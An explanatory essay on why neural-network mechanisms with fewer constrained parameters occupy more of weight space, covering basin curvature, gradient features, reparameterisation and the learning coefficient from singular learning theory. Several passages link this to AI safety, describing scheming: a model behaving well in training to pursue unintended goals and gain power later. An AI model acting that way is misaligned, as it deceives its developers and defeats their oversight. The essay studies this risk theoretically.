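# Why neural-network mechanisms that use fewer parameters occupy more of weight space

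## Weights, mechanisms and the volume of a solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the signals that pass from one unit to the next; the rest are biases, which shift those signals. Training starts with random parameters and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Many parameter settings typically reach an equally low loss. Networks with these settings may work differently inside and give different outputs on inputs outside the training data, so it matters which setting training reaches.

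One argument is based on counting the parameter settings that implement each mechanism. A mechanism that needs exact values for only a few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings implement it. The number of these settings grows exponentially with the number of free parameters. If training tends to end at mechanisms that many settings implement, it should favour those that use few parameters.

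### Weight space and basins

A network's weight space has one axis for each parameter, so each complete setting of the parameters is a single point in that space. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the space has about 31 million dimensions, but a network with two parameters is enough to show what a solution looks like. Suppose the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 2. Every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits the example perfectly, and these settings form a straight line that extends infinitely in both directions. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (2, 0) are both on this line, but for the input (1, 0) the first gives 1 and the second gives 2.

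*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) describes the general case for a network with a single output. Each training example removes at most one dimension from the set of equally good parameter settings, so k examples in an N-dimensional space usually leave a set with at least N − k dimensions.

In practice, a solution only needs to fit the data almost perfectly. A basin is the region around a solution in which the loss stays within a stated tolerance of its minimum. In the example, allowing a tolerance widens the line into a narrow strip of infinite length. A parameter is constrained if a small change to it alone pushes the loss past the tolerance, and free if it can change a lot without doing so. Both weights in the example are constrained, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the solution constrains only one of the two independent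 directions. The number of independent directions that a solution constrains is its number of effective parameters. Where weights can compensate for one another, counting these directions is better than counting individual weights. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature of the basin in each direction.

### One function, several mechanisms

A network's mechanism is the internal computation that produces its outputs, as distinct from the input-output function it computes. The standard example is modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on such sums with 59 numbers instead of 12, and reported two mechanisms. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. In the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two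 numbers and reads the answer from the total. In the Pizza, it averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice the point falls in. This works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. It fails when two numbers sit opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in a network they classed as a Pizza, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

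Later work disputes the example. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. For *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published. They grouped the first-layer neurons by the frequency at which they respond and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, the activity of each group formed the same flat disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

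The same paper does report a real internal difference between two other networks that learn the same sums. One adds the vectors that stand for the two numbers before processing them further, and its first layer forms the disc. The other places the vectors side by side, and its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which preserves the position of each number separately. The two networks have different architectures and therefore different weight spaces. But the side-by-side network could imitate the adding one if every first-layer neuron applied the same weights to both numbers. Its weight space therefore contains both mechanisms, and only the imitation requires these weights to match. This requirement alone doesn't determine which mechanism has more volume, because the two mechanisms may also require different conditions in the later layers.

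The dispute affects any claim about volume, because whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes the computation. A coarse description covers many finer ones, so its volume includes all of theirs. Comparing "some kind of planner" with one particular set of heuristics would therefore bias the result toward the planner.

### The basic sum

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each of which can lie anywhere in a fixed range. One mechanism requires 20 particular parameters each to fall within a window 1/100 as wide as the range, while the other 980 can take any value. A random setting lands in a single window with probability 1/100 and in all 20 with probability 100⁻²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is also the fraction of weight space the mechanism occupies. A second mechanism that does the same job but needs 30 parameters in windows of the same width occupies 100⁻³⁰ of the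 space, or 10⁻⁶⁰. The first mechanism has 10²⁰ times the volume of the second because each of the ten extra windows reduces the volume by a factor of 100. The size of the whole network does not affect this ratio, since each free parameter contributes a factor of one.

This sum treats the constraints as independent and equally tight, and either assumption could be wrong. If the 20 parameters needed windows of 1/1,000 instead of 1/100, the two mechanisms would have the same volume. At 1/10,000, the 30-parameter mechanism would have the larger volume by a factor of 10²⁰. In general, each independent constraint reduces the logarithm of the volume by the logarithm of the range divided by the width of the window, and the mechanism with the smaller total reduction has the larger volume. The number of constraints is a good guide to that total only when the mechanisms' constraints are typically about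 as tight as each other.

Dependence between weights causes a different error. For the strip in the two-weight example, the sum would multiply two narrow windows and count only a small square, although the true region is infinitely long. The sum also counts only one placement of each mechanism. If a mechanism can be placed in many parts of a network, its total volume includes all of those placements, and a mechanism with fewer parameters may have fewer of them.

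### Volume needs a reference distribution

The sum limited the weights to a range for convenience. Real weights have no natural limits, and a free direction can continue forever, as the strip does. Hebbar notes that solution sets generally extend to infinity, which makes literal basin volume close to meaningless because two infinite regions have no useful ratio. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes an example in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Several pixels were never used in the images on which the network's behaviour was compared, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the comparison.

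The remedy is to weight each part of the space by the probability that a network starts there. Hebbar suggests this in a footnote, and Scherlis and Belrose adopt it. Before training, software draws the initial weights from a known distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero. The volume of a basin is then the probability that such a draw lands inside it, so no volume can exceed one. A completely free weight still contributes a factor of one, as in the basic sum.

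The weighting also accounts for where a window lies, which the sum left out. On a bell curve, a window 0.025 standard deviations wide holds about 1/100 of the probability at the centre but only about 1/9,000 three standard deviations out. A mechanism that needs a few very large weights can therefore have a lower probability than one that needs more weights of ordinary size.

The resulting figures are tiny for real networks. Scherlis and Belrose estimate a chance of one in 10 to the power of 360 million that a network drawn from Pythia 31M's initialisation distribution would make nearly the same predictions as the trained model. Their method tends to underestimate this probability, so the exponent is rough. They count a setting of the weights as a neighbour if its predicted probabilities stay close to those of the trained network, whether or not its loss is low. The volume also depends on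 how close the match must be, and the learning coefficient describes how fast the volume shrinks as this tolerance tightens.

Other reference distributions give different answers. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, treat the outcome of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general data, as a distribution of weight settings. Settings that excel at particular tasks fill a negligible fraction of this distribution when the model is small or insufficiently trained, and a substantial fraction when it is large and well trained. This distribution may be more relevant to questions about what later training adds to an existing model, while the initialisation distribution is the natural choice for questions about training from scratch.

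### From volume to a prediction about training

If a network were trained by drawing random parameter settings until one had a low enough loss, the odds between two mechanisms would equal the ratio of their volumes. The 20-parameter mechanism would be 10²⁰ times as likely as the 30-parameter one. Gradient descent instead follows a path downhill from one starting point. According to the volume hypothesis, it still reaches solutions with probability roughly proportional to their volume.

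The strongest version of the claim that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, as Scherlis and Belrose state it, is that training draws from a Bayesian posterior, so the probability of ending at a given setting depends only on its initial probability and its loss. They think this is likely false for real networks. They find it more realistic that the probability of ending in a given basin is proportional to its volume, while the optimiser distorts the distribution within each basin. This is still an assumption that needs testing against trained networks. If the route through weight space matters, a mechanism that gradient descent can build in small steps, each lowering the loss, may appear ahead of one with far more volume. The volume ratios are large enough to outweigh some bias of this kind. In the example, a bias of a million to one against the mechanism with more volume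 would still leave odds of 10¹⁴ in its favour. But the biases of a training procedure might also compound with each parameter, and then the volume ratios would no longer outweigh them.

The assumption matters for AI safety because of scheming, which is behaving well in training in order to gain power later for goals the developers did not intend. Hubinger (2022), in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, pointed out that a scheming model and a faithful one can behave identically throughout training, so which one results depends on inductive bias, the tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Volume in weight space is one possible source of that bias. If a single general-purpose planner with a small goal constrains fewer parameters than many heuristics that each work for only one kind of input, then the planner occupies more of weight space,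 and training would be more likely to produce a system able to scheme.

### Three meanings of "simple"

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) complains that people in this debate often use the word "simplicity" vaguely. He distinguishes several senses, three of which are relevant to volume.

A mechanism can be simple in the sense that a short program would describe it. Hubinger uses this sense when he asks how much code it would take to write down the algorithm in the weights. The answer depends on the programming language, and a short description may need a large network to carry it out. A loop takes a line or two of code, but in a network that passes signals forward once, without sharing weights between layers, every turn of the loop needs its own weights.

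A mechanism can also be simple because it uses few of the network's parameters. Carlsmith calls this parameter simplicity and prefers to work with it, since parameters are a resource that training certainly has to allocate. He concedes that measuring it is a separate question.

The remaining sense of "simple" is having a large volume. Carlsmith warns about what he calls trivial simplicity, which equates being simple with being probable at the outset. In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", merely because more people fit it. If the initialisation distribution is the starting probability, volume is simplicity of this kind. The claim that simple mechanisms have large volume is then true by definition, whereas the claim that mechanisms with few parameters have large volume is substantive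 and could be false. A class of mechanisms can also have a large volume because it has very many members, even if each one is intricate.

In his talk, Hubinger moves from code length to how carefully one would have to aim to hit a given model in the space of all models, which is much closer to volume. Showing that these two measures agree requires a separate argument. The reversal at windows of 1/10,000 showed that inferring large volume from few parameters requires one too.

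Training might also favour mechanisms that use fewer parameters because they leave more parameters for other uses that raise the model's reward, which is the reason Carlsmith finds most compelling. This could happen even if basin size had no influence on where training ended, so finding that trained networks use parameters economically would not by itself confirm the volume hypothesis.

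## Theory from curvature: the number and size of independent features

Two 2022 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, developed a calculus argument that solutions with fewer constrained parameters have more volume around them. The posts approximate the bottom of a basin as a quadratic bowl and calculate the bowl's size from its curvature. This calculation replaces the parameter count with the number of independent ways the parameters can change the outputs on the training data, and the strength of each.

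### Dependent gradients and discarded information

Every training example has a gradient, which lists how fast the network's output on that example changes as each parameter changes. In the two-weight network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the input itself. The example (1, 1) with target 2 has the gradient (1, 1), which is at right angles to the line of solutions. Adding the example (2, 2) with target 4 rules out no more solutions, because its gradient (2, 2) points in the same direction. The example (1, 0) with target 1 has the gradient (1, 0), which points in a different direction, so adding it reduces the line to the single point (1, 1).

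Hebbar extends this to any network with one output in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. He puts the gradients in a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each example. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the network fits the data perfectly and the loss is the squared error. A small move in weight space that changes an output by d then raises the loss by d², while a move that changes no output to first order adds nothing to the loss to second order. The Hessian therefore has the same rank as the table. If that rank is r and the space has N dimensions, the bowl is flat in N − r directions.

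Hebbar attributes the linear dependence between gradients to the network discarding information. Suppose m different inputs produce identical activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, at some layer. Every parameter after that layer affects the m outputs in the same way, so the m gradients can differ only in the entries for the p parameters before it. The gradients therefore span at most p + 1 dimensions and must be linearly dependent when m exceeds p + 1. (Hebbar gives the threshold as p, which omits the part that all the gradients share.) The earlier the network discards the information, the smaller p is. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of unit, strengthen the effect. A ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. When its input is negative, small changes to its incoming weights don't change its output, so the gradient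 entries for those weights are also zero.

The network v·max(0, wx + b) + c has a single ReLU and four parameters. If the unit is off for all of a thousand training inputs, the thousand gradients are identical and constrain only c, so three directions are flat. If the unit is on for some inputs and off for others, there are three independent gradients, so only one direction is flat. Moving along it scales w and b up and v down by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged.

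Spencer Becker-Kahn doubted the reverse inference, from low rank to lost information. Hebbar asked him for a plausible way to get low rank without losing information, and the four-parameter network provides one. If the unit is on for every training input, the network keeps all the inputs distinguishable internally but computes a straight line with slope vw and intercept vb + c. Only those two combinations matter, so the four parameters are redundant and two of the four directions are flat. Discarding information can also produce a flat basin, but after experiments on very small networks, Hebbar himself came to doubt that simple circuits reliably discard information.

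### The volume formula

Rank says how many directions are flat, but nothing about how wide the basin is in the others. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, addressed the width by reading the same table along its rows. A row holds the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter, for every input, so it is a function of the input. This function is that parameter's gradient feature. Write φⱼ for the gradient feature of parameter j and δⱼ for a small change to that parameter. The output on input x then changes by approximately

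δ₁φ₁(x) + δ₂φ₂(x) + … + δ_Nφ_N(x).

At a perfect fit, this change is the whole error. Squaring it and averaging over the training inputs gives the mean squared error, which is the sum of δⱼδₖMⱼₖ over all pairs of parameters, where Mⱼₖ is the average of φⱼ(x)φₖ(x) over the data. The Hessian is 2M.

The average product of two features works like the dot product of two vectors, so a feature's mean square measures its size, and two features are orthogonal if their average product is zero. A suitable rotation of the axes of weight space makes M diagonal. Each new axis is a mixture of parameters with its own combined feature. These combined features are all orthogonal, and the curvature along each axis is proportional to the mean square of its feature. A flat direction is a mixture whose combined feature is zero on every training input.

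Suppose r of these directions have non-zero mean squares m₁ to mᵣ, and let ε be the tolerance. Within those directions the basin is an ellipsoid that extends √(ε/m) from the centre along each axis, and its volume is

Cᵣ × ε^(r/2) / √(m₁ × m₂ × … × mᵣ),

where Cᵣ is the volume of an r-dimensional ball of radius 1. The product under the root is the determinant of M in the constrained directions. Scherlis and Belrose rely on the same geometry to improve their estimates for trained networks: they sample more heavily along the directions in which low curvature makes the ellipsoid long.

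The basic sum assumed a width for each window, whereas the formula derives it from the data and the mechanism, with each constrained direction having a window proportional to √(ε/m). Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 makes every window ten times narrower, so a mechanism with 20 constrained directions loses a factor of 10²⁰ in volume and one with 30 loses 10³⁰. The mechanism with fewer constrained directions therefore has the larger volume once the tolerance is tight enough. At a given tolerance, however, 20 strong features can leave less room than 30 weak ones. The exponent r/2 is the learning coefficient when curvature alone sets the basin's shape, and Scherlis and Belrose note that it equals N/2 if no direction is flat. The learning coefficient also accounts for any limits along flat directions that a quadratic bowl doesn't capture.

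### A worked example with a cosine

McDougall and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the function f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos x. Its three gradient features are the constant 1, x and cos x. The volume also depends on the data, so suppose first that the inputs are spread evenly between −π and π. Each pair of features then has an average product of zero, because positive and negative values cancel. The mean squares of the features are 1, π²/3 and 1/2, and the determinant is their product, about 1.6.

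If the inputs are instead confined to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, cos x stays between 0.995 and 1. It is then nearly constant, so raising Θ₀ while lowering Θ₂ by the same amount barely changes the output. The determinant of M is the product of the features' mean squares, each taken after subtracting the part of that feature that the earlier ones can reproduce. The constant still contributes 1. The mean square of x falls to about 0.0033, and that of the cosine, less its average, is only 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The determinant is therefore about 7 × 10⁻⁹, and the basin is about 15,000 times larger than before. The smaller range of x accounts for a factor of 31, and the cosine being nearly constant accounts for a factor of about 475.

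The formula for f and its number of parameters are the same in both cases, so a basin's volume depends on the training data as well as on the mechanism. A basin can be broad because the data don't constrain part of the mechanism, and it then contains settings that behave very differently on other inputs. In the larger basin, for example, adding 10 to Θ₀ and subtracting 10 from Θ₂ changes the output by at most 0.05 on inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, but by 20 at x = π.

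The factor of 15,000 is also a ratio of unweighted volumes. A commenter on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* pointed out that once the parameters have a starting distribution, it matters a great deal whether the basin is very narrow in a non-flat direction or about half as wide as that distribution. Suppose the three parameters start from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the target is zero everywhere, and the tolerance is a mean squared error of 0.01. With inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the longest axis of the ellipsoid reaches about 95 standard deviations from the centre, where practically no network starts. The probability of starting in the basin is about 0.045, compared with 0.0002 for the wider range of inputs, so the ratio drops to about 220. The factor of 15,000 applies only when the tolerance is tight enough for both basins to fit well inside the starting distribution,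 for example at 10⁻⁸.

In exact arithmetic, the function constrains three directions in both cases. But at a tolerance of 0.01 and with the narrow range of inputs, one of those directions is free in practice. The number of effective parameters therefore also depends on the tolerance.

### Why orthogonal features narrow a basin

The title of the post by McDougall and colleagues is easy to read as a claim that a network with many orthogonal features has a broad basin. Jon Garcia, a commenter, read it this way and asked whether giving an AI more independent measures of value would therefore help it find a broad basin of human-compatible values.

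The formula implies the opposite, because each additional independent feature is another constraint. If the number and size of the features are fixed, making them orthogonal gives the narrowest basin possible. This follows from Hadamard's inequality, which says that the determinant of a matrix like M cannot exceed the product of its diagonal entries, and equals it only if all the other entries are zero. The diagonal entries are the mean squares of the features, so orthogonality makes the determinant as large as their sizes allow, and the volume as small. For two features with mean square 1, the determinant is 1 if they are orthogonal. If their average product is 0.9 instead of 0, the determinant falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the volume rises by a factor of 2.3. At 0.99 the factor is about 7, and at 1 the features are identical and one direction becomes flat. A basin is therefore broad when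 few features, or only small ones, remain after removing everything they have in common.

This affects the comparison between heuristics and a planner. Suppose a network has 100 heuristics, each active on one of 100 equally common kinds of input. The gradient features of any two heuristics are never both non-zero on the same input, so they are orthogonal, and the heuristics gain nothing from overlap. But each feature is zero on 99% of the data, which divides its mean square by 100 and makes the parameter's window ten times wider. If the window for a parameter that matters on every input is 1/100 as wide as the parameter's range, the window for a heuristic's parameter is 1/10 as wide as its range.

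If the windows are treated as separate, as in the basic sum, a planner with 400 constrained parameters occupies 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of weight space, and the heuristics, with six constrained parameters each and 600 in all, occupy 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The planner would occupy more than the heuristics only if it constrained fewer than half as many parameters as they do together. Rarely used parameters get wider windows only because the loss is averaged over all the data. If the network had to stay within the tolerance on every kind of input separately, the heuristics would need the narrow windows too, and the planner would occupy more of weight space because it constrains fewer parameters.

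The original post made no such comparisons. Bushnaq replied to Garcia that the work was far from supporting concrete claims about what training selects, let alone about anything as complex and poorly defined as goals.

### Becker-Kahn's criticisms

Becker-Kahn commented on both posts and then wrote a longer critique, part of which concerns the choice of loss. The derivation above assumes a single output and squared error. For a network with several outputs and some other loss, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs appear between the two gradient features in each product, and M no longer has a simple form. Bushnaq replied that in practice this usually just gives the features of some outputs more weight than those of others. Becker-Kahn accepted that the point mattered less than he had first thought.

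Hebbar worked out in the comments on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that, at a perfect fit, the Hessian has the same rank as the table of gradients. This holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for networks that output probabilities. For cross-entropy, the table must contain the gradients of the probabilities, not of the raw scores from which the network computes them, because adding the same number to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

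The requirement of a perfect fit is harder to remove. Without a perfect fit, the Hessian contains a further term that depends on how the gradients change, and McDougall and colleagues say in a footnote to their post that they are unsure how the calculation then works. A language model can't predict every next word with certainty, so it never fits its data perfectly. In classification, the loss can keep falling as the weights grow without limit, leaving no minimum at which to measure curvature. Hebbar acknowledged this case but left it out of the analysis.

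Becker-Kahn also asked what "feature" means in these posts, since it seemed to mean only a derivative. Bushnaq answered that he used the word as interpretability researchers such as Chris Olah do, for a function from the network's input to the activation of some neurons or a combination of them. The two meanings are the same only for some parameters. In v·max(0, wx + b) + c, the gradient feature of v is max(0, wx + b), which is the activation of the unit, but the gradient feature of w is vx when the unit is on and zero when it is off, which is not the activation of anything in the network.

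The cosine example doesn't show this difference because its three parameters only multiply ready-made functions. Becker-Kahn objected to it for that reason. Bushnaq replied that a network which approximates cos x over many layers will still have cos x as one of its gradient features. This is true for the weight that multiplies the finished cosine, but the parameters that build the cosine have their own gradient features, which also constrain the basin. One concept that a person can recognise inside a network may therefore use many effective parameters, so counting recognisable features doesn't give the volume.

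Becker-Kahn emphasised that a low rank permits a large set of perfect solutions but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a network with two weights computes (w₁² + w₂²)x, and its only example is the input 1 with target 0. The only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the gradient is zero. The Hessian is also zero, so the bowl appears flat in both directions, although the solution is a single point. One example in two dimensions would normally leave a line of solutions, so the lower rank here goes with a smaller set. The basin is a disc of area π√ε, which cannot be calculated from the quadratic formula.

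Becker-Kahn also noted that the theorem behind the count of N − k dimensions for k examples applies only when the network has at least as many parameters as outputs to fit, and large datasets often have more outputs than the network has parameters. Hebbar agreed that he had considered only networks with more parameters than examples. The objection does not apply to the volume formula, because M has one row and one column per parameter regardless of the number of examples.

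Becker-Kahn's broadest complaint is that the mathematics uses no facts about neural networks. The network enters only as a smooth function of its parameters, so the results hold for nearly any smooth function. He expected the argument to give little insight into deep learning unless it used something specific, such as random initialisation, gradient descent or the structure of the layers. Hebbar replied that the written post was groundwork, and that the part about networks was an analysis of ReLUs in an accompanying video. He no longer thought its exact form was relevant to practical networks. He wrote that a version with a small determinant in place of a low rank might be salvageable but was of doubtful value, and he did not think the original post had held up well.

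The concession applies only to Hebbar's explanation of why some solutions are flatter than others. The formula still correctly gives the size of the quadratic bowl for squared error at a perfect fit, but it doesn't show which mechanisms need few or small features, which the argument about planners requires. Hebbar also said his account left out the number of separate solution sets, the widths of the directions that aren't flat, and the distance of solutions from the origin. He thought the first omission was the most important. The determinant gives the widths. Counting solution sets requires knowledge of the architecture, and distance from the origin matters because of the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

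### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had identified a further weakness of curvature five years earlier, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). They were responding to the popular idea that networks in flat basins perform better on new data. Multiplying the weights into a layer of ReLUs by a positive number α, and dividing the weights out of it by α, changes the curvature but leaves the network's function the same.

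The network v·max(0, wx), trained on the single input 1 with target 1, shows the effect. Every pair of positive weights with vw = 1 is a perfect solution, and the curvature across this curve of solutions is proportional to v² + w². That sum is 2 at v = w = 1 and about 100 at w = 10 and v = 0.1, so the basin looks about seven times narrower at the second setting, even though both settings compute the same function by the same mechanism.

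Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a network with one layer of ReLUs, unless its Hessian is zero, has an equivalent setting whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many curvatures at once. If the Hessian has rank r, rescaling can push at least r minus the number of weights in the smallest layer above any chosen value. The unweighted volume of the whole basin does not help either, because they showed that it is infinite for every minimum of the one-layer network with non-zero weights in both layers. To show this, they tracked a small patch of good settings as the rescaling factor α varies. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can enlarge the patch without limit. If the numbers are equal, rescaling produces infinitely many separate patches of the same size, all inside one connected basin.

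Weighting volume by the initialisation distribution deals with both problems. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same basin, which has a single probability, so rescaling the weights can no longer make the mechanism look less common. If both weights start from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the output may differ from 1 by up to 0.01, a random draw lands in the basin about once in 750 attempts. The basin's infinite ends add almost nothing to this probability, since the starting distribution is about 2 × 10²¹ times less dense at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

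Dinh and colleagues also raised a more general version of the objection. The same networks can be described in other coordinates, for instance by recording the logarithm of a positive weight instead of the weight itself, and a suitable choice of coordinates can make any given minimum look flat or sharp. The probability of starting in a basin doesn't depend on the coordinates, as long as they describe the same starting distribution. Using a different distribution changes the probability because it changes where the networks start. Others have instead looked for a better measure of flatness, such as the one proposed in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

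The remedy works fully only for the volume of the whole basin, which is rarely possible to measure. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a smaller neighbourhood, which contains only the settings reachable in a straight line from the trained network without exceeding the tolerance. The solutions with vw = 1 form a curve, which a straight line soon leaves, so the neighbourhoods of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have different volumes even after weighting. Two trained networks with the same mechanism can therefore receive different estimates only because training left their layers with different balances of large and small weights.

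## Theory where curvature vanishes: the learning coefficient and unused parts of a network

The quadratic formula gives a finite volume only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. A single curvature of zero makes the determinant zero and the volume infinite. Leaving out the flat directions avoids this, but the formula then puts no limit on how far the basin extends along them. The loss may also rise along such a direction too slowly to show up in the Hessian.

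Flat directions are normal in neural networks. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that every perfect solution of a ReLU network has at least one direction without curvature. They also examine an older measure of flatness, which compares the volume of a basin with that of a standard bowl of the same dimension. The result is the same at any small tolerance if every direction is curved, but it changes with the tolerance if some directions are flat, so it doesn't give a single measure of flatness in that case. The rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens is still a stable property of the solution, and it can replace curvature in the theory.

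### The volume law

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, the mathematics of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. His central result describes how a basin shrinks as the tolerance ε approaches zero. The volume approaches

c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and when it is 1 the logarithm drops out. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the basin is broader at small tolerances. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt the result to the neighbourhood of one solution, which is the form needed for comparing mechanisms. They also give λ a practical meaning when m is 1: it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the basin each time an already small tolerance halves.

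Networks with one or two weights show how λ behaves. If a network computes wx and its only training example is the input 1 with target 0, the loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2, the value for one ordinary constrained parameter.

If the network computes (wx)² instead, the loss is w⁴ and the interval has a width of 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary weight. The quadratic account would treat w as free because the curvature at w = 0 is zero, but the loss still limits w to this interval.

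A network that computes abx on the same example has the loss a²b². Its perfect solutions form a cross, because either a or b must be zero. If both weights can range from −1 to 1, the share of this square within the tolerance ε is √ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε), using the natural logarithm. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The logarithm comes from the area around the centre, where both weights are small and the arms of the cross widen. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ the share is about 0.056, compared with 0.01 for a single ordinary weight. The solution at the centre has the same λ as one constrained parameter, even though the Hessian there is zero in both directions and so shows no constraint.

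With k ordinary constrained parameters, the loss is a sum of k squares. The basin is a k-dimensional ball of radius √ε, where ε is the loss tolerance, so its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2) and the learning coefficient λ is k/2. Free parameters add nothing to λ. Each further constrained parameter multiplies the volume by roughly √ε, as in the basic calculation with the tolerance setting every window. In a network of fixed size, volume therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters a mechanism leaves free.

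For more complicated losses, Watanabe used a theorem that Hironaka proved in 1964. Near any point, suitable changes of coordinates turn an analytic loss, one that equals a power series there, into a product of powers. Each coordinate then gives a candidate for λ, and λ is the smallest of these. A coordinate raised to the power p gives 1/p, or (h + 1)/p if the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by the h-th power of that coordinate. The multiplicity m is the number of coordinates that give the smallest value. In a²b², both coordinates give 1/2, so m is 2. In w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4. The sum w₁² + w₂² becomes r² in polar coordinates, which multiply areas by r, so λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, in agreement with the k/2 rule. The kink in a ReLU can make the loss non-analytic, whereas smooth units such as tanh keep it analytic.

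Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against curvature. In the network v·max(0, wx), the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have very different curvatures, but λ is 1/2 at both, and the difference in curvature affects only the constant c.

### What the exponent means for a Bayesian learner

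A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the probability the region assigns to the data, weighted by how probable its settings were at the start. Regions with lower free energy end up more probable. After n examples the free energy is approximately

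nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L is the average loss on those examples at the best setting in the region. With n examples, a learner can distinguish average losses that differ by about 1/n, so 1/n acts as the tolerance. The term λ log n is the cost of a basin whose volume shrinks as (1/n)^λ. If two regions fit equally well and both have m = 1, the odds between them are therefore about n raised to the difference in λ.

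The formula also shows how much extra loss a broad basin can offset. If one mechanism's λ is 50 lower than another's, then with 10,000 examples it remains more probable as long as its average loss is no more than about 0.046 above the other's. With a million examples, the margin falls to about 0.0007. A Bayesian learner can thus prefer a rough mechanism with few constraints at first, and move to a more accurate one with more constraints once it has enough data for the lower loss to outweigh the higher λ.

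The Bayesian information criterion, used to choose between statistical models, adds a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter, where n is the number of data points. Murfet and colleagues point out that its derivation assumes a model with no flat directions, so it penalizes neural networks far too heavily. Watanabe's version replaces half the number of parameters with the learning coefficient λ, which makes the total penalty λ log n.

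Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the same expression from the length of a message. A sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with that model's help. A model that occupies a larger volume can be specified less precisely, so its description is shorter. The best such code is about λ log n longer than a code built on the true distribution. This result connects volume with short descriptions in terms of a particular network's weights, but not with short program code. In Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues found that higher estimates of λ tended to go with lower compressibility.

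All these results concern Bayesian learners, so they apply to gradient descent only as far as the volume hypothesis holds.

### An idle unit

The largest savings come from parts of a network that a mechanism doesn't use. For example, a unit might take a weighted sum of 100 inputs and pass it through tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. An outgoing weight a multiplies the result, so the unit adds a × tanh(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀) to the network's output. All the other weights in this example stay fixed.

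If the rest of the network already gives the right answers, anything the unit contributes is an error. As long as its 100 incoming weights have ordinary sizes, that error stays within the tolerance whenever the outgoing weight a is within about √ε of zero. Only a is constrained and the incoming weights are free, so λ is 1/2. The unit can also be idle because all its incoming weights are close to zero, which leaves a free instead. This constrains 100 weights rather than one, so it adds almost nothing to the volume.

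Now suppose the task requires the exact contribution the unit makes at one particular setting of its weights. If no combination of changes to the 101 weights preserves that contribution, all the weights are constrained and λ is 101/2. λ can be lower if the inputs overlap. For example, if two inputs always have the same value, only the sum of their weights matters and λ is 50.

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, each window is about 0.01 wide. Ignoring constant factors, the idle unit multiplies the volume by 10⁻² and the fully used unit multiplies it by 10⁻²⁰². A mechanism that leaves the unit idle therefore has about 10²⁰⁰ times the volume of an otherwise identical one that uses it fully.

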